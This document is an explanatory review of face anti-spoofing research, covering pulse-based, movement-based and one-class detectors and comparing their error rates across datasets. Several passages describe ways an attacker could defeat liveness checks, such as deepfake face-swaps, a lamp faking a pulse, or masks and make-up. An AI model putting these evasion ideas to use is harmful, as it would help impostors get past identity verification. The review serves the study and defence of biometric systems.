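A separate network checks for the shape of a face. Tang's group trained it on live faces and on recordings of four screens, so it depends on labelled spoofs. In a test on 3,000 frames of each kind, it accepted no spoofs and rejected 75 live frames (2.5%). The timing check learned from genuine recordings and uses a preset threshold, but the paper doesn't explain how the researchers chose that threshold.

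Accuracy on live users was 99.8% when they stood still in steady light and 97.3% when they walked down a slope at night. It dropped to 60% under the most violent shaking. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that a silicone mask, or an attacker with an extremely fast camera and screen, may fool the method. They also assume that nobody has tampered with the phone, since an attacker who controls it could learn the colours in advance and inject matching images.

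### Asking for a movement

In Pooshideh's method, the user has to steer a dot on the screen by turning their head, moving it into a circle three times within 15 seconds. The circle appears at random positions along an arc. The program finds the tip of the nose and the two sides of the face, and places the dot according to the difference between the distances from the nose to each side. When a person turns to one side, one distance shrinks and the other grows, but when someone tilts a flat photograph, both shrink by nearly the same proportion, so the dot hardly moves.

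Pooshideh used an existing program to find facial points and needed no training data of its own. The time limit came from trials with live users, and the circle's radius is fixed, so this is the only one of the three remedies whose published version doesn't learn from labelled spoofs.

Seven people made 105 genuine attempts and 126 attempts with spoofs. The method accepted every genuine attempt, rejected all 84 photographs, and accepted two of the 42 replayed videos. Pooshideh reports an APCER of 1.58% across all the spoofs. ISO/IEC requires a separate rate for each kind of spoof, which would be 4.8% for replays. With so few trials, the true failure rate for genuine attempts could be as high as about 3%, even though none failed here.

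Both successful videos contained suitable movements. If a brief touch of the circle is enough, an attacker could improve his chances by showing a head that sweeps slowly back and forth along the arc. He could also follow the instructions himself and use face-swapping software to make the victim's face copy his movements. Ming and colleagues warn that deepfakes, videos altered or generated by learned models, can defeat requests for movement in this way. An attacker who wears a mask can follow the instructions by turning his own head.

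The request also takes time. More than 80% of 23 volunteers found the length of the test about right, but some said they would prefer something faster for unlocking a phone or opening a bank account.

### Detecting a pulse

A mask can have the right shape and move with its wearer, but it hides the pulse that a camera can detect in bare skin. Blood absorbs more light than the tissue around it, and the amount of blood in the skin changes with each heartbeat, so the colour of the face changes too, though too little for most people to notice. Remote photoplethysmography measures the pulse from these colour changes in a video.

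Seibold and colleagues (2025), in *High-quality deepfakes have a heart!*, describe a typical procedure:

1. Find points on the face in each frame and warp the image so that every part of the face stays in the same place.
2. Average the colour over the face in each frame, and combine the red, green and blue values in a way that reduces the effects of skin tone and coloured lighting.
3. Keep only variations between 0.7 and 3 cycles a second, which correspond to 42 to 180 heartbeats a minute.
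4. Measure the strength of each remaining frequency over ten seconds, subtract the strengths found in the background, and take the strongest as the heart rate.

The researchers compared the results with an electrocardiogram, which records the heart's electrical activity. The differences had a standard deviation of 1.39 beats a minute with a ten-second window and 4.15 with a five-second window. Ten seconds may be acceptable when someone opens a bank account, but it is a long time to wait for a phone to unlock.

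A plausible heart rate is weak evidence by itself, because even a video of a wall contains random noise, and after filtering, some frequency between 42 and 180 beats a minute will be the strongest. Comparing regions of the face helps because the same heartbeat changes the brightness of all of them. If the forehead and both cheeks brighten and darken together, the correlations between their signals are close to 1, while independent noise on a mask gives correlations near 0.

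Ming and colleagues describe several detectors that use these ideas. In 2016, Li and colleagues (not the Li of SCEME) measured the pulse in the lower half of the face. The same year, Liu and colleagues compared several regions and gave more weight to those with a strong pulse, which worked better. In 2017, Nowara and colleagues used the forehead and cheeks, plus two areas of background to remove flicker in the room lighting. All three groups trained their final classifiers on labelled spoofs. A builder could instead use live faces alone to set the lowest acceptable correlation, provided those faces covered the lighting and skin tones expected in use.

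According to Ming and colleagues, pulse detectors catch photographs and most masks, including high-quality ones, though the pulse might show through extremely thin masks. They also catch poor video replays but miss good ones, because a recording of a live face contains the colour changes and a good screen can reproduce them. Li's group therefore added a second classifier that examines surface texture, which can detect a screen but not a realistic mask.

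An attacker could also give a mask a false pulse by lighting it with a lamp that brightens and dims 70 times a minute. All regions of the mask would then vary in brightness together. Subtracting the background would expose a lamp that lit the whole room, but possibly not a narrow beam that lit only the mask.

### Dim light, compression and movement

The colour change is often smaller than the smallest step in brightness that a camera records, so measuring it depends on averaging many pixels. If the pulse changes the brightness by 0.2 levels out of 255 and each pixel has random noise of 2 levels, averaging 10,000 pixels divides the noise by the square root of 10,000. That leaves 0.02 levels of noise, a tenth of the change caused by the pulse.

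Dim light makes the pulse harder to detect. If most of the noise comes from the random arrival of light, cutting the light to a quarter cuts the pulse signal to a quarter but the noise only to half. The pulse is then half as strong relative to the noise, so the program needs four times as many pixels or frames to compensate. Flickering light can be worse than steady dim light because it may vary at a plausible heart rate.

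Seibold and colleagues cite a comparison in which learned methods measured the pulse more accurately than fixed formulas under constant light, but less accurately when the light varied. A detector that performs best in a laboratory may therefore be a poor choice for a phone used on a train, where the light changes.

Video compression saves space partly by discarding small changes between frames, such as those the pulse produces. Averaging more pixels may not help, because compression can remove the same change from a whole block of pixels. Without a detectable pulse, a live face resembles a mask, which raises the false positive rate.

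Movement can look like a pulse. If a person nods once a second under a ceiling lamp, the brightness of the face varies at 60 cycles a minute, within the range the filter keeps. If the nodding changed the brightness by 2 levels, that would be ten times the change from the pulse in the example above. Warping the frames keeps the same skin in the same place, but it doesn't remove changes in shading or the blur from fast movement.

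### Heartbeats in deepfakes

Researchers had hoped that the pulse would also expose deepfakes, because they assumed that software generating a new face would lose such faint colour changes. Ming and colleagues reported encouraging results in 2020. To test the assumption, Seibold's group filmed twelve people in a studio and took electrocardiograms of some of them. They then made deepfakes from the videos and checked whether the pulse survived.

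This kind of deepfake takes its head movements and expressions from a driver video and its identity from someone else. The researchers found realistic heart rates in the deepfakes, and the pulse signals correlated significantly with those in the driver videos. They found the same in a public collection of older deepfakes, so the effect doesn't depend only on their own software or studio recordings.

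If an impostor sits in front of a camera while software replaces his face with the victim's, the video may still show the impostor's heartbeat. The pulse is then evidence that a living person was filmed, but not that the face shown is theirs. The test is still useful against an ordinary mask in front of a camera that nobody has tampered with.

The earlier detectors may not have relied on the pulse to spot deepfakes. Seibold and colleagues point to an experiment by Ciftci and co-workers, in which variations between 4.68 and 15 cycles a second separated real videos from deepfakes better than variations at human heart rates did. Those frequencies correspond to about 280 to 900 beats a minute, too fast for a human pulse, so the detector was probably picking up other traces of the deepfake software. Such traces can help identify deepfakes, but a new generator may not leave them.

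A second camera or a random flash can still reveal the flat surface of a screen playing a deepfake. If the attacker bypasses the camera and inserts the deepfake directly into the video feed, these tests help only if the system can confirm that the images came from its own hardware.

Seibold's group suggests checking how blood flow varies across the face. Blood reaches different areas at slightly different times, and a deepfake might reproduce the overall rhythm without the correct delays. Checking only that the forehead and cheeks share a heart rate would probably not be enough, because the driver's pulse could affect all of them. The evidence for checking the delays comes from preliminary experiments, and small delays are harder to measure than heart rate when the video is compressed or the face moves.

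## Training a spoof detector on live faces only

Most of the pulse and lighting detectors measure one physical cue, and their builders used labelled spoofs to decide how a live face should score on it. A builder with no spoofs could instead train a one-class model on live faces alone. Such a model can work from a single ordinary image, without movement, a flash or a second camera.

A good spoof differs very little from a live face. A high-quality print shows the same person, perhaps with slightly less fine texture or a faint reflection from the paper. A live face under a yellow lamp or in front of a cheaper camera may differ far more from the training images than the print does. A network that measures only the overall distance from its training faces could therefore accept the print and reject the live person.

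To test for this, researchers train a detector on one collection of faces and test it on another, recorded by different people with different cameras. Most of the tests below use four public collections of live faces, prints and replayed videos: OULU-NPU, CASIA-MFSD, MSU-MFSD and Replay-Attack. Errors are given as HTER or ACER, a nearly identical average, so random guessing gives 50%.

### An empty map for live faces

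Huang, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *One-Class Face Anti-spoofing via Spoof Cue Map-Guided Feature Learning*, presented OC-SCMNet, a network that turns each image into a "spoof cue map" of the same size. The map should be zero everywhere for a live face and clearly above zero in places for a spoof. (Pei-Kai Huang's group at National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan also built the next two detectors, SLIP and UFDANet.)

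One part of the network, F, reduces an image x to a list of features, and another, E, turns the features into a map. On live images, training minimises

‖E(F(x))‖²,

the sum of the squared values in the map. With nothing but live images, the easiest solution is for E to output an empty map for every input. To prevent this, a third network, G, generates features for imaginary spoofs. The program draws a random map m made of overlapping polygons, feeds it to G with some random noise n, and adjusts G to reduce

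‖E(G(n, m)) − m‖².

It then adjusts E to reproduce m from the same features, so an empty map is no longer always the right answer.

G could still keep producing the same few features, so a memory bank stores 16 of G's earlier outputs, and training penalises new ones that resemble them. The finished detector uses only F and E, and its score is the average absolute value of the map.

When the detector was trained on live faces from CASIA and tested on Replay-Attack, the error was 30.8% with random noise in place of G's features, 21.4% with G but no memory bank, and 7.3% with both G and the memory bank. When it was trained on live faces from Replay-Attack and tested on CASIA, the three errors were 39.1%, 28.8% and 17.4%.

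The 7.3% error is probably too low. Huang's group tried several sizes of memory bank and ten limits on similarity, then kept the values with the lowest error on that same test, which contains spoofs. Changing the similarity limit alone moved the error between 7.3% and 20.6%.

Labelled spoofs also influenced the threshold. The researchers used the Youden index, which selects the threshold with the highest value of

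J = true positive rate − false positive rate.

J equals 1 − 2 × HTER, so maximising J is the same as minimising HTER. Huang and colleagues don't specify which images they used to choose the threshold. If they used the test images, the published HTER is the lowest any threshold could have produced. SLIP and UFDANet also choose the threshold that maximises J.

### Describing spoofs in words

*SLIP* (Huang, Chong and colleagues, 2025) replaces the random polygons with written descriptions of spoofs. It builds on CLIP, a pair of networks trained on captioned pictures to give an image and a matching description similar features, so a decoder trained partly on text can also work on images.

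The researchers wrote "live prompts", which call the picture a real face, and "spoof prompts", which describe a fake face with part of it, such as the upper part, covered by a mask or a photograph. Each spoof prompt comes with a map that has a filled square over the covered part. Live prompts and live images come with empty maps. The decoder learns to produce the right map from the features of a prompt or an image.

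Two further steps make the text more useful:

1. Neutral prompts describe a picture of a face without indicating whether it is live. Training pushes their features away from those of the live and spoof prompts, and pulls live images towards the live prompts. This should make the detector rely less on a face's general appearance.
2. A fusion network mixes the features of a live image with those of a spoof prompt, to imitate a picture of a spoof. The decoder has to produce the prompt's map from this mixture.

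In use, SLIP runs only the image half of CLIP and the decoder, and averages the map as OC-SCMNet does.

The researchers measured the effect of each component by training on three collections and testing on Replay-Attack. The error was 34.4% with random noise in place of the prompts and 26.6% with the prompts. The first step above reduced it to 19.5% and the second to 15.7%. The wording of the prompts also mattered. Without either step, prompts that said only "spoof" or "fake" gave an error of 30.9%, compared with 26.6% for prompts that named an object and a position. The researchers attribute this difference to CLIP having learned what paper and masks look like but not the abstract idea of a spoof.

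SLIP needs no spoof images in training, but it depends on people's knowledge of spoofs. It may be less able to detect an attack that uses a material nobody thought to describe.

SLIP's error averaged 18.4% over the four standard tests within OULU-NPU. When the researchers trained it on three of the four collections and tested it on the remaining one, the average was 21.9%, against 27.0% for OC-SCMNet. In this comparison, OC-SCMNet's error on Replay-Attack was 21.4% after training on data that included CASIA, whereas the earlier paper reported 7.3% after training on CASIA alone. Huang and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it adds to the suspicion that the 7.3% depended on settings chosen for that test.

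*Learning Unknown Spoof Prompts for Generalized Face Anti-Spoofing* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces fixed-sentence prompts with adjustable features learned from live faces in a single collection. Training pulls the prompts for real faces towards the features of those faces and pushes several spoof prompts away. It also keeps the spoof prompts different from one another so that they cover a range of attacks, and ties them loosely to a large language model's knowledge of spoofs so that they don't become meaningless.

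Jiang's group reports state-of-the-art results on nine datasets. But the most dangerous spoofs look almost like live faces, and pushing spoof prompts away from live faces could leave the prompts describing only obvious spoofs. The link to existing knowledge should reduce this risk.

### Separating the face from the recording

UFDANet deals directly with the problem of new cameras and rooms. Huang, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Feature Disentanglement and Augmentation Network for One-class Face Anti-spoofing*, start from two observations about a live image. The face and the background share a camera and usually the same lighting, while different patches of the face share whatever marks it as live. The network therefore computes two lists of features, l for signs of life and d for signs of the recording, and training reduces

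1 − cos(d_face, d_background), 1 − cos(l_patch 1, l_patch 2) and cos(l_face, d_face),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two lists, equal to 1 when they point the same way. The first term makes the recording features agree between face and background. The second makes the signs of life agree between patches, and the third keeps the two kinds of feature apart. A fourth term checks that l and d together still contain enough information to rebuild the original features.

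The program then distorts l to imitate a spoof, using a memory bank for variety, and alters d to imitate a live face in front of an unfamiliar camera. A classifier learns to reject the imitation spoofs and accept the imitation live faces, and its output is the detector's score. UFDANet compares the face with the background only during training, to shape the features.

Patches of one face also share a skin tone and an age, which the background lacks. None of the terms prevents l from encoding these along with signs of life, so the detector might more often mistake live people for spoofs if they differ from those in the training images.

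When the detector was trained on CASIA and tested on Replay-Attack, separating the features and using random noise as the imitation spoofs gave an error of 33.6%. Distorting l instead of using random noise reduced the error to 17.1%, and adding the memory bank reduced it to 12.4%. Adding imitation cameras lowered it to 8.0%, and a further term that keeps those imitations realistic lowered it to 5.3%.

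| Training and test collections | OC-SCMNet | UFDANet |
|---|---|---|
| CASIA to Replay-Attack | 7.29% | 5.29% |
| Replay-Attack to CASIA | 17.44% | 17.43% |
| MSU and Replay-Attack to CASIA | 21.67% | 21.66% |
| MSU and Replay-Attack to OULU-NPU | 22.03% | 21.92% |

UFDANet improves noticeably on OC-SCMNet only in the first row, the test Huang and colleagues also used to judge each component. In the other three rows, separating the face from the recording makes almost no difference, although those tests also involve new cameras and rooms. Within OULU-NPU, though, the average error fell from 21.7% to 18.5%.

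### Isolation forests

In *Autoencoders for Open-Set Presentation Attack Detection*, Bastos, George and colleagues describe AOPAD, a system developed partly at the Idiap research institute in Switzerland. Its auto-encoder predicts several descriptors that engineers already use to find spoofs, rather than rebuilding the input image. One descriptor captures fine texture by encoding how each pixel's brightness compares with that of its neighbours. Another removes much of the effect of lighting by subtracting a blurred copy of the image from the original on a logarithmic scale.

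Training uses only live faces and minimises the mean squared difference between the predicted and actual descriptors. A spoof should then produce unusual activations. AOPAD takes activations from a middle layer of the decoder and clusters those of the live training faces, because different phones or lighting can divide live faces into separate groups. It then trains an isolation forest for each cluster.

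An isolation forest is a set of randomly built decision trees. To build each tree, a program takes a sample of the training examples, picks one measurement at random, and splits the sample at a random value between that measurement's lowest and highest values. It splits each part the same way until every example is alone or the tree reaches a set depth. Suppose the values are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20. The first split has a 16 in 19 chance (84%) of falling between 4 and 20, which isolates the 20. Isolating the 2 takes at least two splits, one on each side.

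A new face passes through the splits of every tree, and the forest averages the number h that it meets. The usual anomaly score is

2^(−h/c),

where c is the average expected for a sample of that size, about 10.2 for 256 examples. A face that meets 4 splits on average scores 0.76, and one that meets 12 scores 0.44. The higher score is more suspicious, because a few random splits were enough to separate that face from the rest.

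AOPAD accepts a face if any of its forests accepts it. The threshold comes from a setting called contamination, which is the share of training examples that a forest should treat as anomalies. Bastos's group chose this share and the number of clusters using a measure of how compact and well separated the clusters are. They computed this measure on live faces only, so AOPAD's threshold, unlike the Youden threshold, uses no labelled spoofs.

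However, a forest with a contamination of 14% rejects about 14% of the live faces it was trained on, and compact clusters don't indicate how many rejected users an operator can tolerate. The group used this value on RECOD-MPAD, a collection that imitates phone unlocking, and AOPAD rejected 13.8% of live test faces.

For comparison, the paper also reports errors with a threshold set using labelled spoofs. The last column shows results for AOPAD trained on a different dataset, WMCA.

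| Test collection | Threshold from live faces | Threshold from labelled spoofs | Trained on WMCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECOD-MPAD | 16.0% | 4.1% | 21.1% |
| OULU-NPU | 26.4% | 24.5% | 31.3% |
| MSU-MFSD | 2.5% | 2.5% | 5.4% |
| Replay-Attack | 4.4% | 3.8% | 7.2% |

On RECOD-MPAD, using labelled spoofs only to adjust the threshold cut the error by about three quarters. Labelled spoofs made little difference on the other three collections.

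The rise in the last column came mostly from more live faces being rejected. On MSU, the share of live faces rejected rose from 2.9% to 8.4%, while the share of spoofs accepted rose only from 2.1% to 2.4%. The other collections show the same pattern, as one would expect if AOPAD misclassifies live faces from an unfamiliar camera as spoofs.

Using a single forest instead of one per cluster raised the error from 26.4% to 30.2% on OULU-NPU and from 2.5% to 5.5% on MSU. The WMCA result is harder to interpret because Bastos and colleagues list only one cluster for that dataset, yet report that clustering reduced the error from 22.0% to 18.5%.

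They also say the method uses no spoof images, even for tuning. But they chose the encoder by comparing error rates on live faces and spoofs, and chose the decoder layer for its "performance", which probably refers to the same error rates.

### Learning from unsorted images

The operator of a door camera may have plenty of face images but no record of which ones are spoofs. *Towards Unsupervised Domain Generalization for Face Anti-Spoofing*, by Liu, Chen and colleagues, presents UDG-FAS, a method that learns from such unlabeled images. It adapts a standard technique that makes two altered copies of an image and trains a network to give them similar features. On faces, the standard version grouped images by person and by the collection they came from instead of separating live faces from spoofs.

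UDG-FAS makes three changes:

1. It cuts one copy into four patches, rotates each at random, and averages the features of two at a time. This scrambles the layout of the face but preserves the texture of paper or a screen, which usually appears in every patch.
2. It pulls each image towards its nearest neighbour in the same collection, which may show a different person but is often of the same class.
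3. It does the same with the nearest neighbour in another collection, after rescaling each collection's features to the same mean and spread.

After further training on labelled images, the average error was 9.3% across the four tests that each leave out one collection. The error rose to 13.6% without the scrambled patches, 13.0% without neighbours from other collections, and 11.6% without neighbours from the same collection.

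Training without labels may separate spoofs from live faces, but labels are still needed to identify which group is which. Liu's team tested the network without further training by classifying each test image from the labels of its ten nearest neighbours, and the average error was 18.5%. The researchers don't explain where they got those labels. When they trained the network further with labels for only 5% of the training data, about two people per collection, the error was 15.6%. UDG-FAS thus reduces the number of labels needed, but a complete detector still requires some.

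The research collections also contain many spoofs by design. If only one door-camera image in 10,000 were a spoof, its nearest neighbour would often be a live face, and the second and third steps would pull the two classes together. When Liu and colleagues added live faces from the web, the average error fell from 9.3% to 8.0%, but the original collections still supplied plenty of spoofs. The researchers didn't test a mixture in which spoofs were rare.

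### The case for using labels

Detectors trained on labelled spoofs usually make fewer errors than one-class detectors. The table below gives average errors and includes the best detector trained with labels in each published comparison, leaving out UDG-FAS. In the tests on three collections, Huang and colleagues compared SLIP only with other one-class detectors, so the result for a detector trained with labels in that row comes from Liu and colleagues.

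| Test | Best labelled detector | OC-SCMNet | SLIP | UFDANet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within OULU-NPU | 0.6% | 21.7% | 18.4% | 18.5% |
| Three collections to a fourth | 9.8% | 27.0% | 21.9% | Not tested |
| Two collections to another | 19.6% | 21.9% | Not tested | 21.8% |
| One collection to another | 18.1% | 12.4% | Not tested | 11.4% |
| Kinds of spoof absent from training | 36.9% | 29.6% | 26.3% | Not tested |

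Labels help a great deal when the training spoofs resemble the test spoofs. They help less as the training data become less varied, and detectors trained only on live faces do better when the training data come from a single collection. This is a rough pattern because the rows use different test collections.

Researchers who favour one-class training reply that a labelled detector may learn the peculiarities of the spoofs it was trained on and miss new kinds. The last row supports them, since both one-class detectors did better than the two labelled ones when averaged over six tests with kinds of spoof missing from the training data. Bastos's group found something similar within HQ-WMCA, a collection that includes infrared images. With every kind of spoof in the training data, the best labelled detector had an error of 1.4%, against 7.0% for AOPAD. AOPAD had the lower error when the group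 left out one kind at a time.

But in another test with unfamiliar prints and replays, labelled detectors did better, with average AUCs of 0.88 to 0.90 listed by Liu's group, compared with 0.70 for an older one-class method. A labelled detector can therefore transfer to new spoofs, at least when they resemble the ones it was trained on. The one-class detectors also had error rates of 26% to 30% on unfamiliar spoofs, which is too high for most uses.

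A builder without a large set of labelled spoofs can still make a few with a printer. Huang's group added a single spoof image to OC-SCMNet's training and trained the generator to produce features similar to that image's. When the detector was trained on Replay-Attack and tested on CASIA, the error fell from 17.4% to 1.1%. The average error with two training collections fell from 21.9% to 8.7%, less than half that of the best detector trained with labels. Within OULU-NPU, the error fell less, from 21.7% to 15.8%. The researchers picked the image at random and gave one result per test, so it isn't clear how much the gain depends on which spoof is used.

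## How reliability varies from one kind of spoof to another

A detector trained on a few home-made prints may accept a silicone mask or a heavily made-up face. To estimate how well a detector handles a kind of spoof it wasn't trained on, researchers leave one kind out of training and use it only for testing. They often use the SiW-Mv2 ("Spoofing in the Wild") dataset. Khan (2026), in *Face Presentation Attack Detection via Content-Adaptive Spatial Operators*, lists 915 spoof videos of fourteen kinds and 785 videos of live faces in it. The spoofs include prints, screens, masks, make-up and coverings that hide only part of the face.

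### Withholding one kind at a time

In the leave-one-out test, researchers train a detector on live faces and thirteen kinds of spoof, then test it on other live faces and the fourteenth kind. They repeat this for every kind, so the full results come from fourteen separately trained detectors. Someone building a detector for actual use would train it on all fourteen kinds, so the results are useful as a forecast of how that detector would handle a fifteenth.

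Each of these detectors trains on thirteen kinds of labelled spoof, so none is label-free. The withheld kind also tends to resemble some of the thirteen. A detector that hasn't been trained on silicone masks, for example, has still been trained on half masks, transparent masks, paper masks and mannequin heads. A detector trained only on live faces lacks this advantage, and withholding a kind of spoof doesn't change its training. A stricter test would withhold a whole category, such as every kind of make-up, but neither of the research groups whose results appear below ran one.

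Ranking a leave-one-out error of 3% ahead of a live-only error of 7% would therefore be a mistake. The two numbers may also be averaged differently. A leave-one-out mean weights each kind of spoof equally, whereas a single error rate for all spoofs together gives the most weight to the kind with the most videos.

Even two results on SiW-Mv2 can be hard to compare. Khan's detector, a small network designed for phones, had an HTER of 3.11% in a test that withheld no kind of spoof from training. CP-JEPA, another detector, averaged 3.36% in the leave-one-out test. The difference of 0.25 percentage points doesn't measure how much unfamiliar spoofs add to the error, because the networks differ and Khan's used one threshold for all fourteen kinds.

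### Two recent detectors on SiW-Mv2

CP-JEPA comes from Yusuf, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation for Face Presentation Attack Detection*. It adapts the image half of CLIP, the network trained on captioned pictures that SLIP also uses. Training leaves CLIP's original weights alone and adds a small correction to some of its matrices,

W = W₀ + BA,

where W₀ is an original matrix of 768 by 768 numbers, B has only eight columns and A only eight rows. The correction has 12,288 adjustable numbers, compared with 589,824 in the full matrix.

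The network first learns to separate labelled live faces from labelled spoofs. Then the program divides each image into 196 patches and blanks out 30% of them. The network predicts the features of the missing patches from the remaining ones. Training reduces 1 − cos(ẑ, t), where ẑ is the prediction and the target t comes from a slowly updated copy of the network that receives the whole image. The network must also classify the face with the patches missing, which may reduce its reliance on one revealing spot.

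Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CPG-PAD*, also adapt CLIP, but they first search its features for patterns that recur in live faces and in spoofs. They cut training images into small squares, collect CLIP's features for each square in a matrix A, and find the matrices U and W that minimise

‖A − UWᵀ‖²,

with no negative numbers in U. Each of the 15 columns of W describes one pattern, and U records how strongly each square contains it. In one large collection, the patterns included eye holes cut in paper and the fold lines of a bent sheet. CPG-PAD then learns to mark where each pattern occurs as well as to classify the face.

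The table gives the HTER, in per cent, for each withheld kind of spoof. It also includes the baseline published with the collection in 2022 and results from Gonzalez-Soler and co-workers, who used CLIP without changing its weights. Impersonation make-up makes the wearer resemble someone else, obfuscation make-up hides who the wearer is, and cosmetic make-up is the everyday kind.

| Withheld kind | 2022 baseline | Unchanged CLIP | CP-JEPA | CPG-PAD |
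|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photograph | 9.60 | 11.72 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Replay on a screen | 17.90 | 16.27 | 9.22 | 2.62 |
| Paper mask | 0.60 | 0.19 | 3.76 | 0.00 |
| Silicone mask | 9.20 | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Half mask | 8.00 | 3.51 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Transparent mask | 0.00 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 0.57 |
| Mannequin head | 4.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Partial covering, eyes | 2.70 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
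| Partial covering, mouth | 1.10 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Paper glasses | 11.90 | 1.62 | 2.30 | 0.19 |
| "Funny eye" covering | 29.50 | 13.46 | 11.57 | 4.45 |
| Impersonation make-up | 24.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Obfuscation make-up | 1.30 | 8.60 | 12.49 | 0.77 |
| Cosmetic make-up | 10.90 | 11.37 | 3.45 | 4.19 |
| Mean | 9.40 | 5.11 | 3.36 | 1.02 |

CP-JEPA does worst on obfuscation make-up, with a half total error rate (HTER) of 12.49%. Since HTER averages the rate of accepted spoofs and the rate of rejected genuine faces, the detector may have accepted as many as 25% of those spoofs. CPG-PAD does worst on the "funny eye" covering.

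CP-JEPA's HTER of 0.19% on seven kinds of spoof probably comes from rejecting one live video in each case, possibly the same one. The rates at which CPG-PAD rejected live faces all fit a test set of 261 live videos. Rejecting one of them gives a BPCER of 0.38%, and an HTER of 0.19% if the detector accepts no spoofs.

CPG-PAD has the lower mean, but its test was more lenient. Zhang and colleagues took the threshold from the test scores and acknowledge that this may make the results too optimistic. In a test on four collections of prints and replays, setting the threshold on other images raised the average error only from 2.08% to 2.28%. They didn't repeat that check on SiW-Mv2, where a threshold taken from the test scores can be fitted to each withheld kind of spoof separately.

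Yusuf and colleagues fixed their thresholds before the test, but they used labelled development images from the target data to choose which saved version of the network to use. They don't explain whether those images included the withheld kind of spoof on SiW-Mv2. They also didn't test CP-JEPA on SiW-Mv2 after training it without the missing patches, so it isn't clear that this part of the training helps against unfamiliar spoofs. On the four collections of prints and replays, the second stage gave an average error of 3.74%, compared with 3.97% for continuing the ordinary training.

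### What each spoof leaves for a detector to find

Masks and mannequin heads were mostly easy for both recent detectors to catch. A mask covers most of the visible skin with another material, which usually looks too smooth or reflects light differently, and its edges show around the eyes and mouth. These signs are large enough to remain visible in a small image.

Replays were among the three kinds of spoof that all four detectors in the table handled worst. A replay shows a recording of real skin on a screen, so the only signs of the spoof are the screen's pixel pattern, reflections on the glass and the border around the picture. CP-JEPA crops each video frame to the face with a modest margin and resizes it to 224 pixels square, which can remove the border and blur the pixel pattern.

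An experiment by Khan suggests that his detector relies heavily on fine detail. On ROSE-Youtu, a collection of prints, replays and paper masks, its half total error rate (HTER) was 0.61% with images 512 pixels square, 0.82% at 256 pixels and 7.70% at 64 pixels. Shrinking an image removes other information too, but this is the pattern we would expect if much of the evidence came from the texture of paper and screens.

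Make-up leaves the fewest detectable traces of any spoof because it changes only the colour and texture of the face's surface. The face is real, with the right shape, natural movement and a pulse, so it will probably pass the checks that expose a flat screen or a lifeless mask. A second camera would help detect replays but not make-up.

Cosmetic make-up is difficult to classify because many genuine users wear it. SiW-Mv2 counts it as a spoof, and a detector that learns to flag it may reject people wearing ordinary make-up. A camera can't record the wearer's intention, which determines whether the same make-up is an attack.

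With a partial covering, most of the face is live skin, so a network that classifies the face as a whole could easily accept it. The edge where the covering meets the skin is a strong clue for a network that examines small areas, and both recent detectors did well on three of the four coverings. The exception was the "funny eye" covering, which was among the three worst kinds of spoof for every detector, even though the training spoofs included paper glasses and another covering over the eyes. Neither group explains why.

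CPG-PAD's search for local patterns seems to help with some kinds of spoof. Zhang's group compared it with a simpler adaptation of CLIP that lacked the patterns. With them, the error fell from 10.64% to 4.45% on the "funny eye" covering and from 14.79% to 0.77% on obfuscation make-up, but stayed at 2.62% on replays. The lack of cut holes or folds on a screen may be part of the reason, but not all of it, since make-up has none either.

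The make-up results are also a reason to be cautious about calling any kind of spoof inherently hard. CP-JEPA did worst on obfuscation make-up, which was one of the easier kinds for the 2022 baseline, while the baseline did badly on impersonation make-up. SiW-Mv2 averages 65 videos per kind, so a few difficult videos can change a kind's position in the table.

### Familiar spoofs and unfamiliar cameras

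The leave-one-out test changes the kind of spoof but takes its training and test videos from the same collection. In *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection*, Lorenz, George and Marcel (2026) instead changed the collection and kept the kinds of spoof roughly the same. They trained each detector on one of the four collections of prints and replays used in most tests of live-only detectors, then tested it on the other three.

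They wanted to know whether large networks trained for general purposes already extract what a spoof detector needs. They took 24 such networks, left them unchanged, and trained only one layer on top. If the network reduces an image to a list of numbers h, the added layer computes

z = w · h + b and p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ),

where p is the estimated probability that the face is live. Training adjusts only the weights w and the constant b, using labelled faces and spoofs.

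The largest version of InternViT, with about 5.5 billion parameters, had an average error of 1.6% when the training and test images came from the same collection and 32.0% when they came from different collections. When the researchers trained it on Replay-Attack and tested it on OULU-NPU, the error was 50.3%, no better than guessing. One of the smallest networks in the study, a version of CLIP with about 90 million parameters, had the lowest average error across different collections, at 31.6%.

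These errors on familiar kinds of spoof are far higher than the SiW-Mv2 table's errors on unfamiliar ones. A new camera may therefore raise error more than a new kind of spoof does, though part of the gap is due to training only one layer. Networks that adapt further do better. On the same twelve pairings of the four collections, the average error was 11.4% for CP-JEPA and 5.3% for CPG-PAD. Both had some help from the target collection, since Yusuf's group used labelled images from it to choose a version of the network and Zhang's group used test scores from it to set the threshold.

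Lorenz and colleagues also tested InternVL3-14B, a model that handles both pictures and text, by having it judge the faces directly without any spoof training. Its error rates on the four collections average 35.3%, although the paper's text gives 28.8%. General knowledge of what photographs and screens look like is not enough to detect spoofs reliably, at least for this model.

### Live-only detectors on masks, wigs and tattoos

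Most live-only detectors have been tested only on prints and replays. Bastos and colleagues tested AOPAD, the isolation-forest detector developed partly at Idiap, on two collections with many kinds of spoof, so its results are more informative. The first collection, WMCA, contains prints, replays, fake heads, glasses, wigs and masks (paper, rigid and flexible). The second, HQ-WMCA, also has make-up and tattoos.

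On HQ-WMCA, AOPAD accepted 7.1% of spoofs and rejected 6.9% of live faces. On WMCA, it accepted 9.0% of spoofs but rejected 28.0% of live faces. One likely reason is that AOPAD received infrared images on HQ-WMCA but only colour images on WMCA. Materials that look alike in ordinary light can reflect infrared differently, so a mask that looks like skin may stand out in an infrared image.

For WMCA, the paper also lists three detectors that learned from labelled spoofs, with one kind withheld at a time:

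| Detector | Labelled spoofs in training | Spoofs accepted | Live faces rejected | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOPAD | None | 9.0% | 28.0% | 18.5% |
| MCCNN-GMM | All kinds but one | 15.4% | 3.9% | 9.7% |
| MC-LBP-SVM | All kinds but one | 38.9% | 0.2% | 19.5% |
| MCCNN (BCE) | All kinds but one | 62.0% | 0.0% | 31.0% |

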